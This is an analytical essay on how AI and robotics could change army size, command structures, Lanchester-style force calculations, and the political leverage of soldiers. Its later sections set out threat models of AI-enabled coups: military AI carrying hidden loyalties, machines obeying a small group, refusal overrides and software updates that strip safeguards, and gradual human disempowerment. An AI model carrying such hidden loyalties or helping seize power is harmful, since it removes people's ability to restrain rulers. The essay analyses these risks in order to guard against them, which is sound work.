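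Speed may make the strict rule harder to keep than staffing does. Since the 1980s, some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode for attacks too fast for their crews to handle. Armed forces have rarely used these modes in combat, and American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003. Scharre expects fighting at machine speed to spread over several decades, until people direct a battle somewhat like a coach on the sidelines. He doesn't think armies want this, but a rival whose machines make faster decisions, even if they are worse ones, could push them into it.

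Other decisions are so rare that reserving them for people takes almost no labour. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and judged it a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Staffing that post takes a handful of people in a force of hundreds of thousands. Overseeing AI also creates jobs. Both armed services committees in the US Congress included provisions for teams to manage and assess AI models in their versions of the 2026 defence bill, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

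### Automating a unit of 1,000

Suppose that a unit of 1,000 people has 600 in support and 400 in combat. If machines and software can take over half of the support work and a tenth of the combat work, the unit needs 300 people in support and 360 in combat. It can then do with 660 people what it used to do with 1,000. If s and c are the automated shares of support and combat, the general formula is:

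people needed = 600 × (1 − s) + 400 × (1 − c)

The US Army has a larger share of support posts than this invented unit. Applying the same two rates to the Army's enlisted occupations leaves about 610 of every 1,000 posts.

AGI without capable robots would mainly affect desk jobs. If the unit's 600 support posts divide as they do in the Army, about 250 are desk jobs and 350 are physical. Automating only the desk jobs, even all of them, would leave 750 people in the unit. The rates in the next table are also invented. Without robots, the 10% saving in physical support might come from better-timed repairs and deliveries.

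| Assumption | Desk work automated | Physical support automated | Combat automated | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that assists staff | 50% | 0% | 0% | 875 |
| AGI without capable robots | 80% | 10% | 5% | 745 |
| AGI with robots that do most support work | 80% | 70% | 10% | 515 |
| AGI with robots that can also fight | 90% | 90% | 80% | 140 |

Adding robots that can repair, load and carry cuts the unit by another 230 people, 210 of them in physical support. A forecast of AGI that covers only cognitive work is therefore little help in predicting whether an army will need 745 people or 515 in the unit. The estimate in the last row depends on robots that can search buildings and hold ground, which infantry still mostly do in Ukraine.

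The amount of support a unit needs also depends on how many combat soldiers it has. In the original example, each combat soldier needs one and a half people in support, so 40 fewer soldiers in combat would remove 60 support posts. Machines were already going to do half of that work, so the unit shrinks by a further 30 people, from 660 to 630. But the machines that replace the 40 soldiers also need support. If each of them creates as much support work as one soldier did, the unit still needs 660 people.

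Desk work may also be harder to cut than it looks. A study of military staffs, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that small AI-supported staffs produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones. The best design also held up best when Chinese forces tried to disrupt it. However, the study recommends having officers who can audit the AI's recommendations and take over when networks fail. An army that follows this advice must keep enough trained staff to run a headquarters without AI, which is more than it needs when the AI is working.

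Automated analysis also depends on the people who supply the information, so replacing the analysts does not by itself fix bad data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. Scharre recounts that KGB agents, whose superiors judged them by how much they reported, filled it with worthless data.

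### Why the army may not shrink

If automation lets 660 people do the work of 1,000, a state with an enemy has little reason to dismiss the other 340. By keeping all 1,000 and buying the extra machines, it can field about one and a half times its old strength. If it dismisses the 340 and its enemy dismisses nobody, the enemy gets that advantage instead. Two rivals could therefore automate the same share of their work and both keep every soldier.

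Greater efficiency can increase the demand for people. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, applies Jevons's paradox to drone warfare. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Similarly, if a drone crew of four can do what once took a platoon, commanders may ask for many more drone crews.

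Armies that are short of recruits can also fill gaps with people freed by automation. In the 2022 fiscal year, the US Army wanted 60,000 new active-duty soldiers and got 44,901, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Population Representation in the Military Services* (2025). The Army National Guard reached 65% of its goal. Automating 13% of the enlisted desk jobs in the 2019 figures would have freed enough people to match the active-duty shortfall of 15,099. Not all of them would have been suitable replacements, because a 40-year-old payroll clerk cannot simply move to an infantry squad.

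Troop cuts become more attractive when the money for machines has to come out of the pay budget. A government may then prefer 700 soldiers with modern equipment to 1,000 without it, even if it would like to have all 1,000 and the equipment.

### How many units one person can direct

A commander has to find out what each unit is doing, decide what it should do next and pass on the order. If each unit needs two minutes of attention in every 20, one person can direct at most ten units and has no time left to plan. Coordination also gets harder with more units, because the number of pairs that could get in each other's way rises from 10 with five units to 1,225 with 50.

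Scharre argues that armies have a hierarchy of squads, platoons, companies and battalions predominantly because of the limits of human cognition, since nobody could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. He points out that many team sports have between about five and a dozen players on a side. A football match with 100 players per side and 50 balls would require a completely different organisation, but he thinks a swarm of robots could coordinate one.

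A force needs fewer leaders if each one can direct more subordinates. If each leader directs s subordinates, then N soldiers need N/s leaders, who need N/s² leaders above them, and so on, for a total of roughly N/(s − 1). With five subordinates per leader, 10,000 soldiers need about 2,500 leaders in six layers. With 50 per leader, they need 205 in three layers. A force of machines would not need most of the other 2,300 leaders. An army of people would have to keep some of them, because squad leaders also fight, train recruits and keep frightened soldiers together.

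AI could raise the limit by handling routine requests. If it dealt with nine out of ten, the commander in the first example could direct 100 units instead of ten. But averages are misleading in battle, because many units may need a decision in the same minute and the requests that still reach the commander would be the hardest.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND expect less change in how armies organise command. Their study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. They conclude that neither a single machine general nor fully independent swarms would take over. Armies would keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units choose how to achieve them. According to the summary in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by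 Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, this is because forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and better AI helps both but doesn't give either the other's information.

Scharre explains why armies have so many layers, while the RAND researchers explain why some decisions belong near the front. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army could remove three of its six layers and still let each remaining unit choose its own route.

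*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, another Army War College article, describes how this might work. In its example, AI identifies heat signatures in a ravine as a probable artillery staging point, and a soldier requests a strike through Ukraine's DELTA system while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the wider situation. Delegation also carries a risk, according to the study of military staffs, because decentralised AI agents can work at cross purposes if they lack a common command logic.

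All of this depends on a working link between people and machines, which an enemy can jam. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players fought company-sized battles between American and Russian forces under rules that included jamming. The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit, unlike the crewed and fully autonomous ones. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait, which spares soldiers the most dangerous tasks but replaces few soldiers. The experiment consisted of only two games with assumed capabilities, so it is better evidence of how officers might use such machines than of who would win.

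### Lanchester's square law

Machines would also change how large an armed force can be. RAND researchers Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe a long-running debate in American defence policy over whether to have a few advanced weapons or many cheap ones. One recent proposal for the second approach would fill the sea around Taiwan with uncrewed systems to stop a Chinese invasion. The researchers compare the two approaches using a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War.

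Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side. Each unit of force A destroys enemy units at the rate a, and each unit of force B does so at the rate b. The losses are then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating from the starting numbers A₀ and B₀ gives the square law:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Force A wins if aA₀² is larger than bB₀², so a force's fighting strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If force B is three times as large, A needs units nine times as good to match it.

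Suppose that 100 units of quality 9 meet 400 units of quality 1. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 100² = 90,000, and the larger one has a strength of 400² = 160,000. The larger force destroys the smaller one and has about 265 units left, which is the square root of the difference in strength, so it loses about 135.

### Where the law fails

The square law assumes that every unit can see and reach every enemy, that units switch to a new target immediately, and that both sides fight until one has no units left. It also ignores terrain, ammunition, reinforcements and luck. Some of these simplifications can reverse the result.

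If the 400 weaker units arrive in four waves of 100, the better force beats each wave in turn and has about 75 units left at the end. Each wave takes only 10,000 off its strength of 90,000. A commander with the larger force must therefore concentrate it, which is difficult when enemy drones watch every road. If the battle breaks up into one-on-one duels, as it might inside a town, a force's strength is proportional to its number of units rather than to the square of that number, which Lanchester called the linear law. The better force then has a strength of 900 against 400 and wins with 56 units left.

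Human troops usually retreat or surrender long before they lose their last unit. Machines don't have to, and they can share targets by radio, so a battle between swarms might fit the square law better than most battles of the past century. But a one-way attack drone destroys itself when it attacks, which makes it closer to ammunition than to a "unit" in the equations.

Missiles also arrive in bursts instead of a steady exchange of fire. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* mentions the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, who modelled this directly:

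ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles shot down) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose that 20 small boats each fire two accurate missiles at five warships. Each warship can shoot down six, so 10 of the 40 missiles get through. If two hits disable a ship, all five are out of action. With 15 boats, a quarter fewer, the warships shoot down all 30 missiles and lose nothing. This gives a strong reason to buy slightly more cheap weapons than the enemy can stop. Ukraine has shown that attackers can have a cost advantage at sea. Scharre says that Ukraine used explosive boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

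### RAND's numbers on quantity and quality

The RAND study's central example pits 300 autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. ScienceBlog describes the fighters as able to kill nine enemies for every loss. Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The ninefold advantage would produce a nine-to-one exchange only if the numbers were equal. In this battle, the fighters destroy about 646 drones, or about two each.

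ScienceBlog says that the swarm wins "every time", but a small error in the estimate of the fighters' quality would change the winner. The two sides would be equal if there were 900 drones instead of 950, or if each fighter were ten times as good as a drone instead of nine.

The figure of nine comes from the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The RAND researchers suggest that this is about as large as a quality advantage can get against a sophisticated opponent, but one pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. American pilots also often attacked the jets during take-off and landing, when they were slow, and Lanchester's equations don't account for this.

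The argument from cost is stronger. The study estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern crewed fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the same money, an air force could buy 4.7 times as many of the robotic fighters, which under the square law makes up for a quality disadvantage of about 22 to 1. To match opponents that are nine times as good, it would need three times as many aircraft, which would cost 64% as much as the opponents' fleet.

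An autonomous aircraft is cheaper partly because it has no pilot and so needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. It also needs no training flights, so an air force could store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally. But the cost advantage shrinks quickly if the buyer keeps adding sensors and other features. If the drone costs half as much as the fighter instead of a fifth, the same budget buys only twice as many drones as fighters, which makes up for a quality gap of just 4 to 1. The drone also needs enough range to reach the battle, or it is useless however little it costs.

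Replacing crewed fighters with a larger fleet of drones does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. Suppose that a crewed fighter needs 20 people, including its pilot and mechanics, so that 300 fighters need 6,000. A fleet of 950 drones would need fewer people only if each drone needed fewer than about 6.3. If the drones sat in storage and needed two people each, the total would be 1,900. If every drone had its own remote pilot, mechanics and launch crew, the cheaper drone fleet could easily need more people than the fighters did.

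### Hiding from AI

Lanchester's equations treat every unit as visible, and the RAND researchers doubt that AI will make this true. They expect armies to use "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a system could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. It might also deliberately reveal a few real units to make the false ones more believable. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had already proposed the idea and argued that software for detecting fakes would help little, because it needs genuine signals for comparison. An enemy could spoil the comparison by inserting false flaws into its own real traffic.

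The RAND study also gives a mathematical reason why even a superintelligent AI could not be guaranteed to find everything. Combining reports from many sensors into one consistent picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, so the AI might not find the answer before it was too late. It also could not analyse information it doesn't have. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile, so the argument does not show that hiding will usually succeed.

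Experience in Ukraine partly suggests the opposite. Scharre reports that soldiers there can hardly gather for an assault because drones overhead see them preparing. If forces remain easier to find than to hide, an army will keep its people scattered and far back, and send machines into the open. If hiding becomes easier, small groups of soldiers could survive nearer the front, but they would need large numbers of decoys.

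AI-equipped forces would also have a weakness that human armies lack, because drones running the same compromised software might all fail together. The RAND researchers expect AI to help cyber defence by writing software with fewer flaws, but they warn that the AI systems also give attackers a new target. An army that fears such a failure would keep some crewed units, and therefore more people than the staffing calculation suggests.

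### From trained people to production

In a long war, the number of machines at the front depends on how fast factories make them and how long they last. If factories deliver 6,000 a month and each machine survives for two months on average, the force settles at 12,000 machines. Doubling production doubles the force, which under the square law makes up for an enemy whose machines are four times as good. Doubling the average lifespan also doubles the force, so better protection and repair can increase its size as much as a new factory can.

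Whether the number of people still limits the size of the force depends on how many people each machine needs. With one operator per machine, 12,000 machines need 12,000 operators. A second factory would not help until the army had trained another 12,000, which takes about four months per person in some Ukrainian units. With one supervisor for every 50 machines and one mechanic for every 20, the same force needs 240 supervisors and 600 mechanics. An extra thousand recruits would then add very little, and the army would want more factories.

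Osburg and colleagues say this requires machines that cost orders of magnitude less than today's purpose-built military systems and are just capable enough to do their part of the mission. If buyers keep to that standard, a country with fewer soldiers and more industry could outnumber a more populous enemy. Computing power would also become a military supply. According to the study of military staffs, using AI agents in command first requires large investments in computing power.

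Work that moves from the front to factories still requires people. If each drone needs 20 hours of work, building 6,000 a month takes 750 workers, not counting those who make the parts. These workers are civilians, and losses at the front do not reduce their number, though an enemy can bomb the factories. As robots take over more of the production, output is limited less by the number of workers and more by materials, energy and machine tools.

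Building more machines would also relieve only the shortages that machines can fill. An army would need more of some specialists, such as officers who can tell when an AI's plan is wrong, and good ones take years to train.

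## What history shows about technology, army size and the political weight of soldiers

Since the mid-19th century, technology has twice changed how many soldiers states need. Railways let states move and feed millions of soldiers, and long-range precision weapons later made such large armies less useful. Both changes took decades, so governments and voters had time to adapt. Many scholars also think mass armies gave ordinary men political influence, because rulers needed the support of the people they armed. If so, replacing soldiers with machines could weaken this restraint on rulers.

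### Railways and the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measures the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table covers only years when one of these states was at war. The last column shows army size as a share of the country's population.

| Century | Average army | Largest army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
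| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2 million | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 12.5 million | 3.4% |

The average army grew fivefold between the 17th and 19th centuries, but its share of the population hardly changed. Supply was the main limit on army size. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but wagons could not carry enough food for hundreds of thousands of them, so armies took what they needed from the surrounding farmland. Napoleon's troops moved fast, partly because they would otherwise have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859, and the telegraph let commanders control much larger forces.

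Onorato and his co-authors compared each country's wartime armies before and after three dates. After 1859, armies were about 2 million soldiers larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical weapons, armies were 1.2 million soldiers smaller and the share was 2 points lower. They found no clear change after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit its appeals to patriotism with creating the mass army.

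A more direct test compares army size with the length of each country's railways. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy. Adjusting for track length removes most of the jump in army size after 1859, as expected if railways caused it. Patriotism may still have mattered later, because literacy, which the study uses as a rough measure of national feeling, was associated with larger armies only where there were many railways.

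States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size. But in a sample of mostly European countries, private owners held 93% of the track in 1860 and 74% in 1900, and governments that expected a war tended to take over existing lines instead of building new ones. A more serious weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the two world wars, and leaving them both out changes the results considerably.

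The evidence on the later decline is weaker still, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and cruise missiles spread at about the same time as satellites and large nuclear arsenals. The estimated effect of having cruise missiles also varies widely, from about 400,000 fewer soldiers in the simplest calculation to 3.3 to 3.7 million fewer after the adjustments, which is more than the average wartime army of the century. Britain ended conscription in 1960, before these missiles were practical, and the United States ended it in 1973 after an unpopular war. Precision weapons probably made smaller armies possible, but budgets and politics also influenced when each country reduced its army.

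These changes were slow compared with the forecasts for AI. Railways first played a major part in a war in 1859, but Onorato and colleagues found that the size of the British army changed most sharply in 1914, 55 years later. The US military shrank from about 3.5 million active-duty members at the height of the Vietnam War to 1.27 million in 2024, a fall of 1.8% a year. An army that automated half of its posts within ten years and cut those posts would shrink by 6.7% a year.

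### Why some armies choose machines over soldiers

Technology determines what an army can buy, but what it does buy also depends on the wars its government expects. Sechser and Saunders (2010), in *The Army You Have*, studied why some armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier than others between 1979 and 2001. Vehicles are useful against another regular army, but an army needs many soldiers to fight insurgents, who hide among civilians, and tanks can get in the way.

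Countries that had recently failed to defeat insurgents on their own territory had fewer vehicles per soldier than other countries, while those that had failed abroad had slightly more. In *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (2014), Saunders and Sechser explain that a government cannot avoid fighting a rebellion at home, so it invests in soldiers for future conflicts. A government that has lost a war abroad can decide never to fight that kind of war again. The United States fitted this pattern in 2014, when it planned to shrink its army after Iraq and Afghanistan and spend more on ships and aircraft. Saunders and Sechser doubted that the change would last, because presidents often order the kind of intervention that a smaller army cannot carry out.

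The study suggests that two states with the same AI would automate at different speeds if they faced different threats. A state preparing to fight a rival's fleet has a strong reason to replace people with machines, while one fighting rebels in its own cities would want to keep its infantry, because tanks are bad at searching houses and telling fighters from bystanders. If robots became good at both, governments that fear their own people would have the most to gain from buying them. These governments also have the most reason to worry about whether their soldiers will obey.

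### Votes and taxes in return for military service

The idea that military service earns political rights is at least 2,400 years old. An anonymous Athenian writer of the 5th century BC, who disliked democracy, conceded that it was fair for poor citizens to share power because they rowed the warships that made the city strong. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a modern version of the argument. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late 18th century. To make people willing to fight, elites provided more public services and took less for themselves. They also used policies such as nation-building to make the population more alike, which shows that a ruler can try to change what soldiers want instead of providing it.

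If military service led to the vote, voting rights should have followed soon after universal conscription, which ended richer men's right to buy their way out of service. The table compares the dates Onorato and his co-authors give for universal conscription with the years when all or nearly all men above a minimum age gained the vote in national elections.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for men | How long the vote took |
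|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 | 58 years |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 years |
| France | 1905 | 1848 | came 57 years earlier |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 years |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |

Only Italy and Britain fit well with the idea of a link between military service and the vote. Italy's law of 1912 gave the vote to men over 30, and to younger men who could read or had served in the armed forces. Britain's law of 1918 let servicemen vote from the age of 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. Parliament clearly connected voting with service, although it also gave the vote to most women over 30, who could not be conscripted.

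Elsewhere, rulers drafted men for decades without giving them a vote. This may be because conscription gives soldiers little leverage until a large war makes the government desperate for them, which would also explain why so many reforms came between 1917 and 1919. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, long before it sent a mass army anywhere, so wider voting rights did not always require such a war.

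Among the great powers, democracies mobilised 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more of their population in wartime than other states did, a large difference compared with the 20th-century average of 3.4%. But their armies were not larger in absolute terms. This comparison tests whether democracy helps a state recruit, so it cannot show whether the need for recruits led rulers to accept democracy.

The case that mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich is stronger. Paying every soldier in a huge army a normal wage would require ruinous taxes, so governments conscript them, which amounts to taxing young men in the form of labour. It is then hard to defend letting wealthy people stay at home and profit from the war. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and conscription began in 1917. Onorato and his co-authors cite research linking the mass wars of the 20th century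 to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the richest people's share of income. Wars are also expensive, but that alone doesn't explain why taxes rose on the rich, because a government could have raised the money mainly from the poor. By 1925 the top US rate was back down to 25%, so whatever leverage soldiers had did not last long in peacetime.

The period after mass armies disappeared is more relevant to automation. The great-power democracies have needed far fewer soldiers since 1970, and none of them has taken the vote away from ordinary citizens as a result. Rights that people won partly through service can therefore survive when the state no longer needs that service. This is only a partial test, because these states still depended on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and police officers, and AI could reduce that dependence too.

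### Soldiers who would not fire

Soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing its orders. In March 1917, crowds in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, protested over food shortages, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered the army to restore order. On 11 March soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment shot into a crowd and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out, killed their captain and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. The tsar's generals advised him to give up the throne, and he did on 15 March.

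The mass army contributed directly to this result. The government had filled Petrograd, its capital, with soldiers without securing their loyalty. Many were recent conscripts waiting to go to the front, and they had more in common with the crowd than with their officers.

A much smaller group was decisive in Moscow in August 1991. Soviet hardliners, among them the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, gathered his supporters in and around the parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, a KGB special unit, would not go ahead and other commanders held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. The plotters' indecision also contributed to the coup's failure, but they could not take the building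 without people willing to attack it.

Alpha was a unit of professionals, so this kind of restraint does not require a mass army. It exists as long as the people a leader needs for a particular task can refuse, even if there are only a few hundred. The shrinking of armies since 1970 has therefore not removed it, but automation might do so by replacing those people.

### How automated forces could help a coup

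*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation and that AI could end this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helps build military AI could give it a loyalty that stays hidden until the decisive moment. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into an opponent's computers.

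For armies, the argument depends on four premises:

1. Taking or keeping power by force requires many people to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, and this possibility restrains leaders.
3. Machines can replace enough of these people.
4. The machines will obey a small group.

The events of 1917 and 1991 support the first premise, and a simple calculation shows why the number of units matters. Suppose a plot needs ten military units, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten obey is only 35%. If machines do the work of seven units, only three human units need to obey, and the plot's chance of success rises to 73%. In reality, soldiers watch one another, so refusals spread, as they did in Petrograd. This makes the outcome harder to predict and probably makes cautious leaders less willing to try.

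Critics of the second premise can point out that soldiers have often carried out brutal orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His army went in without him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A court martial later sent Xu to prison for five years. Rulers have also avoided relying on their own citizens to fight. In some battles of the Thirty Years War, more than four fifths of the soldiers under Swedish command were foreigners.

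This objection shows that the restraint is unreliable, but the number of known refusals is a poor measure of its strength, because a leader who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order. Automation would change little in a country where soldiers would have fired anyway, however quickly it happened. It would remove the most restraint where soldiers are likely to refuse, which includes most established democracies. Speed matters more in those countries, because voters would have several elections in which to react if automation took 20 years, but a single government could begin and finish it if it took three.

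Human soldiers are also a danger to elected governments, because they carry out most coups. In Moscow the tank crews obeyed the plotters' order to enter the city. An automated army that reliably followed the law would not carry out such an order from an ambitious general. Whether automation makes coups more likely therefore depends on who controls the machines.

### Would rulers still need technicians and suppliers?

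Armed machines need people to repair, load and update them, and those people could refuse to work. The third premise is therefore false for today's armies, and it could stay false for some time after AGI if robots are slow to become able to do this work.

But replacing "enough" people means something different for a coup than for a war. A plotter needs to control a capital for a few days. Drones that are already armed and charged can operate for that long without new parts, so a strike by chip factory workers would come too late. Suppliers and mechanics are a greater restraint on a ruler trying to stay in power for years, because the machines will eventually break down. Even then, a few hundred well-paid technicians are easier to watch, bribe or threaten than half a million soldiers.

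In a slow transition, some of the soldiers' influence would pass to new groups, such as drone operators and software engineers. These groups would have time to form professional associations and develop a shared sense of which orders they would refuse, as officers did over generations. A rapid transition might not give them that time, and it could also leave the new force poorly supported, because training mechanics and building factories takes longer than copying software. Quickly automating the units that guard the capital would be the most dangerous change, even if the rest of the army were still mostly human.

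### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers can build a machine that refuses an order, so the fourth premise depends on what people choose to build. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and that no single person be able to control it.

A government could require several officials to approve any use of armed machines inside the country. If three officials must agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an illegal order, all three will approve it once in a thousand cases. But if the leader chooses them for their loyalty and each has an 80% chance of approving, the order goes through 51% of the time. The power to appoint and dismiss these officials therefore matters more than their number. It would be safer if a court and the legislature each chose one. Safeguards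 lower in the chain of command do not solve the problem. American nuclear missile officers work in pairs so that neither can launch alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

A machine that decides for itself whether to obey orders has other weaknesses. In a disputed election, it may have to decide who the lawful president is, and a plotter could feed it false news. Soldiers face the same difficulty, but thousands of them will reach different conclusions, and a few refusals may be enough to stop an operation. Thousands of drones running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. Good design could make them more dependable than any human army, but a single flaw or hidden instruction could make them all act wrongly at once.

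Commanders will also resist machines that refuse orders too readily, since an enemy could exploit this by dressing its soldiers as civilians. They will ask for a way to override refusals, and whoever controls the override can then get past the safeguard. Software updates pose a similar problem, because a government can use them to remove protections that an earlier government added to machines already in service.

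These safeguards have to be in place before the army depends on the machines. Writing standards, testing systems and passing laws take years, and a government that has already automated its forces has less reason to accept limits on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the effect of technology advancing ten times faster. For institutions that cannot speed up, it would be as if technology advanced at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI could help draft and test the rules, but legislators would still have to read, debate and vote on them.

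### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could also lose this influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Competition pushes each organisation to replace people with cheaper or better AI, since those that hold back fall behind. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. The same process could happen in armies without a disloyal general. Each defence ministry would replace soldiers because its rivals were doing so, and every step might be lawful and popular.

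The least certain part of this argument is how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of this need is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They note that wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century. The nearest comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Several of them have few elections and low taxes, which fits the argument, although political scientists disagree about how much of this oil causes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so existing institutions may survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work.

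A slow change offers much less protection here than it does against a coup. People have time to notice and organise, but each step may seem too harmless to protest. A rapid change would be easier to see, but it would also be harder to reverse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A major war could interrupt that progress by destroying factories or cutting off the supply of chips. The government would then need large numbers of soldiers again, and those soldiers would regain some of their bargaining power unless the state could force them to serve.

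## Whether a lead in AGI would become a lasting military advantage

A state that automates its army gains little if its rivals do the same a few months later. To change the balance of power permanently, the state leading in AGI would have to turn the technology into weapons before anyone caught up, and those weapons would have to work against opponents with nuclear missiles. Some writers think a lead of a few months could be enough. Their argument is most plausible for cyberattacks, which need no factories, and least plausible for a disarming nuclear strike, in which the attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost every enemy warhead.

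### The case that a few months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund that bets on AI, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the resulting advantage to the coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

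Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring military superiority, even over a nuclear power. The leading state could use better sensors to find submarines, sabotage missiles with millions of mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down an opponent's forces.

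The argument that a lead in AGI would become a lasting military advantage has four steps: one state has a lead, the lead grows or at least lasts, it produces better weapons, and the state fields them before its rivals catch up. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect such dominance also assume the leading state can keep its AI under control. Aschenbrenner considers this difficult, and he wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it could pause for six months to make its systems safe. A country only six months ahead would have no lead left for weapons after such a pause.

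### How far behind the rivals are

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late September 2026, the comparison site Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best open model, which anyone can download and run. That difference of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into months. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic had three when METR examined it that autumn, so the true lead may be longer.

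China might close the gap if it tried harder. In a CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers, Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not yet as focused on it as Silicon Valley's. Aschenbrenner expects that focus to grow once the government sees what the technology can do. He notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, which would help it power very large data centres.

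Rivals could also steal the technology. A trained model is a file, and copying it would end a lead in model quality within days. When Aschenbrenner wrote, he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal either their research ideas or a finished AI system able to do AI research. He was arguing for better security, but poor security is also a reason to doubt that a lead would last. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first, which assumes that a follower can copy the leader.

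A country that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it. If it had a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only a tenth as many copies, so the leader would still have ten times as many doing research. The same limit applies to open models, although every country can get those at the same time and without spying.

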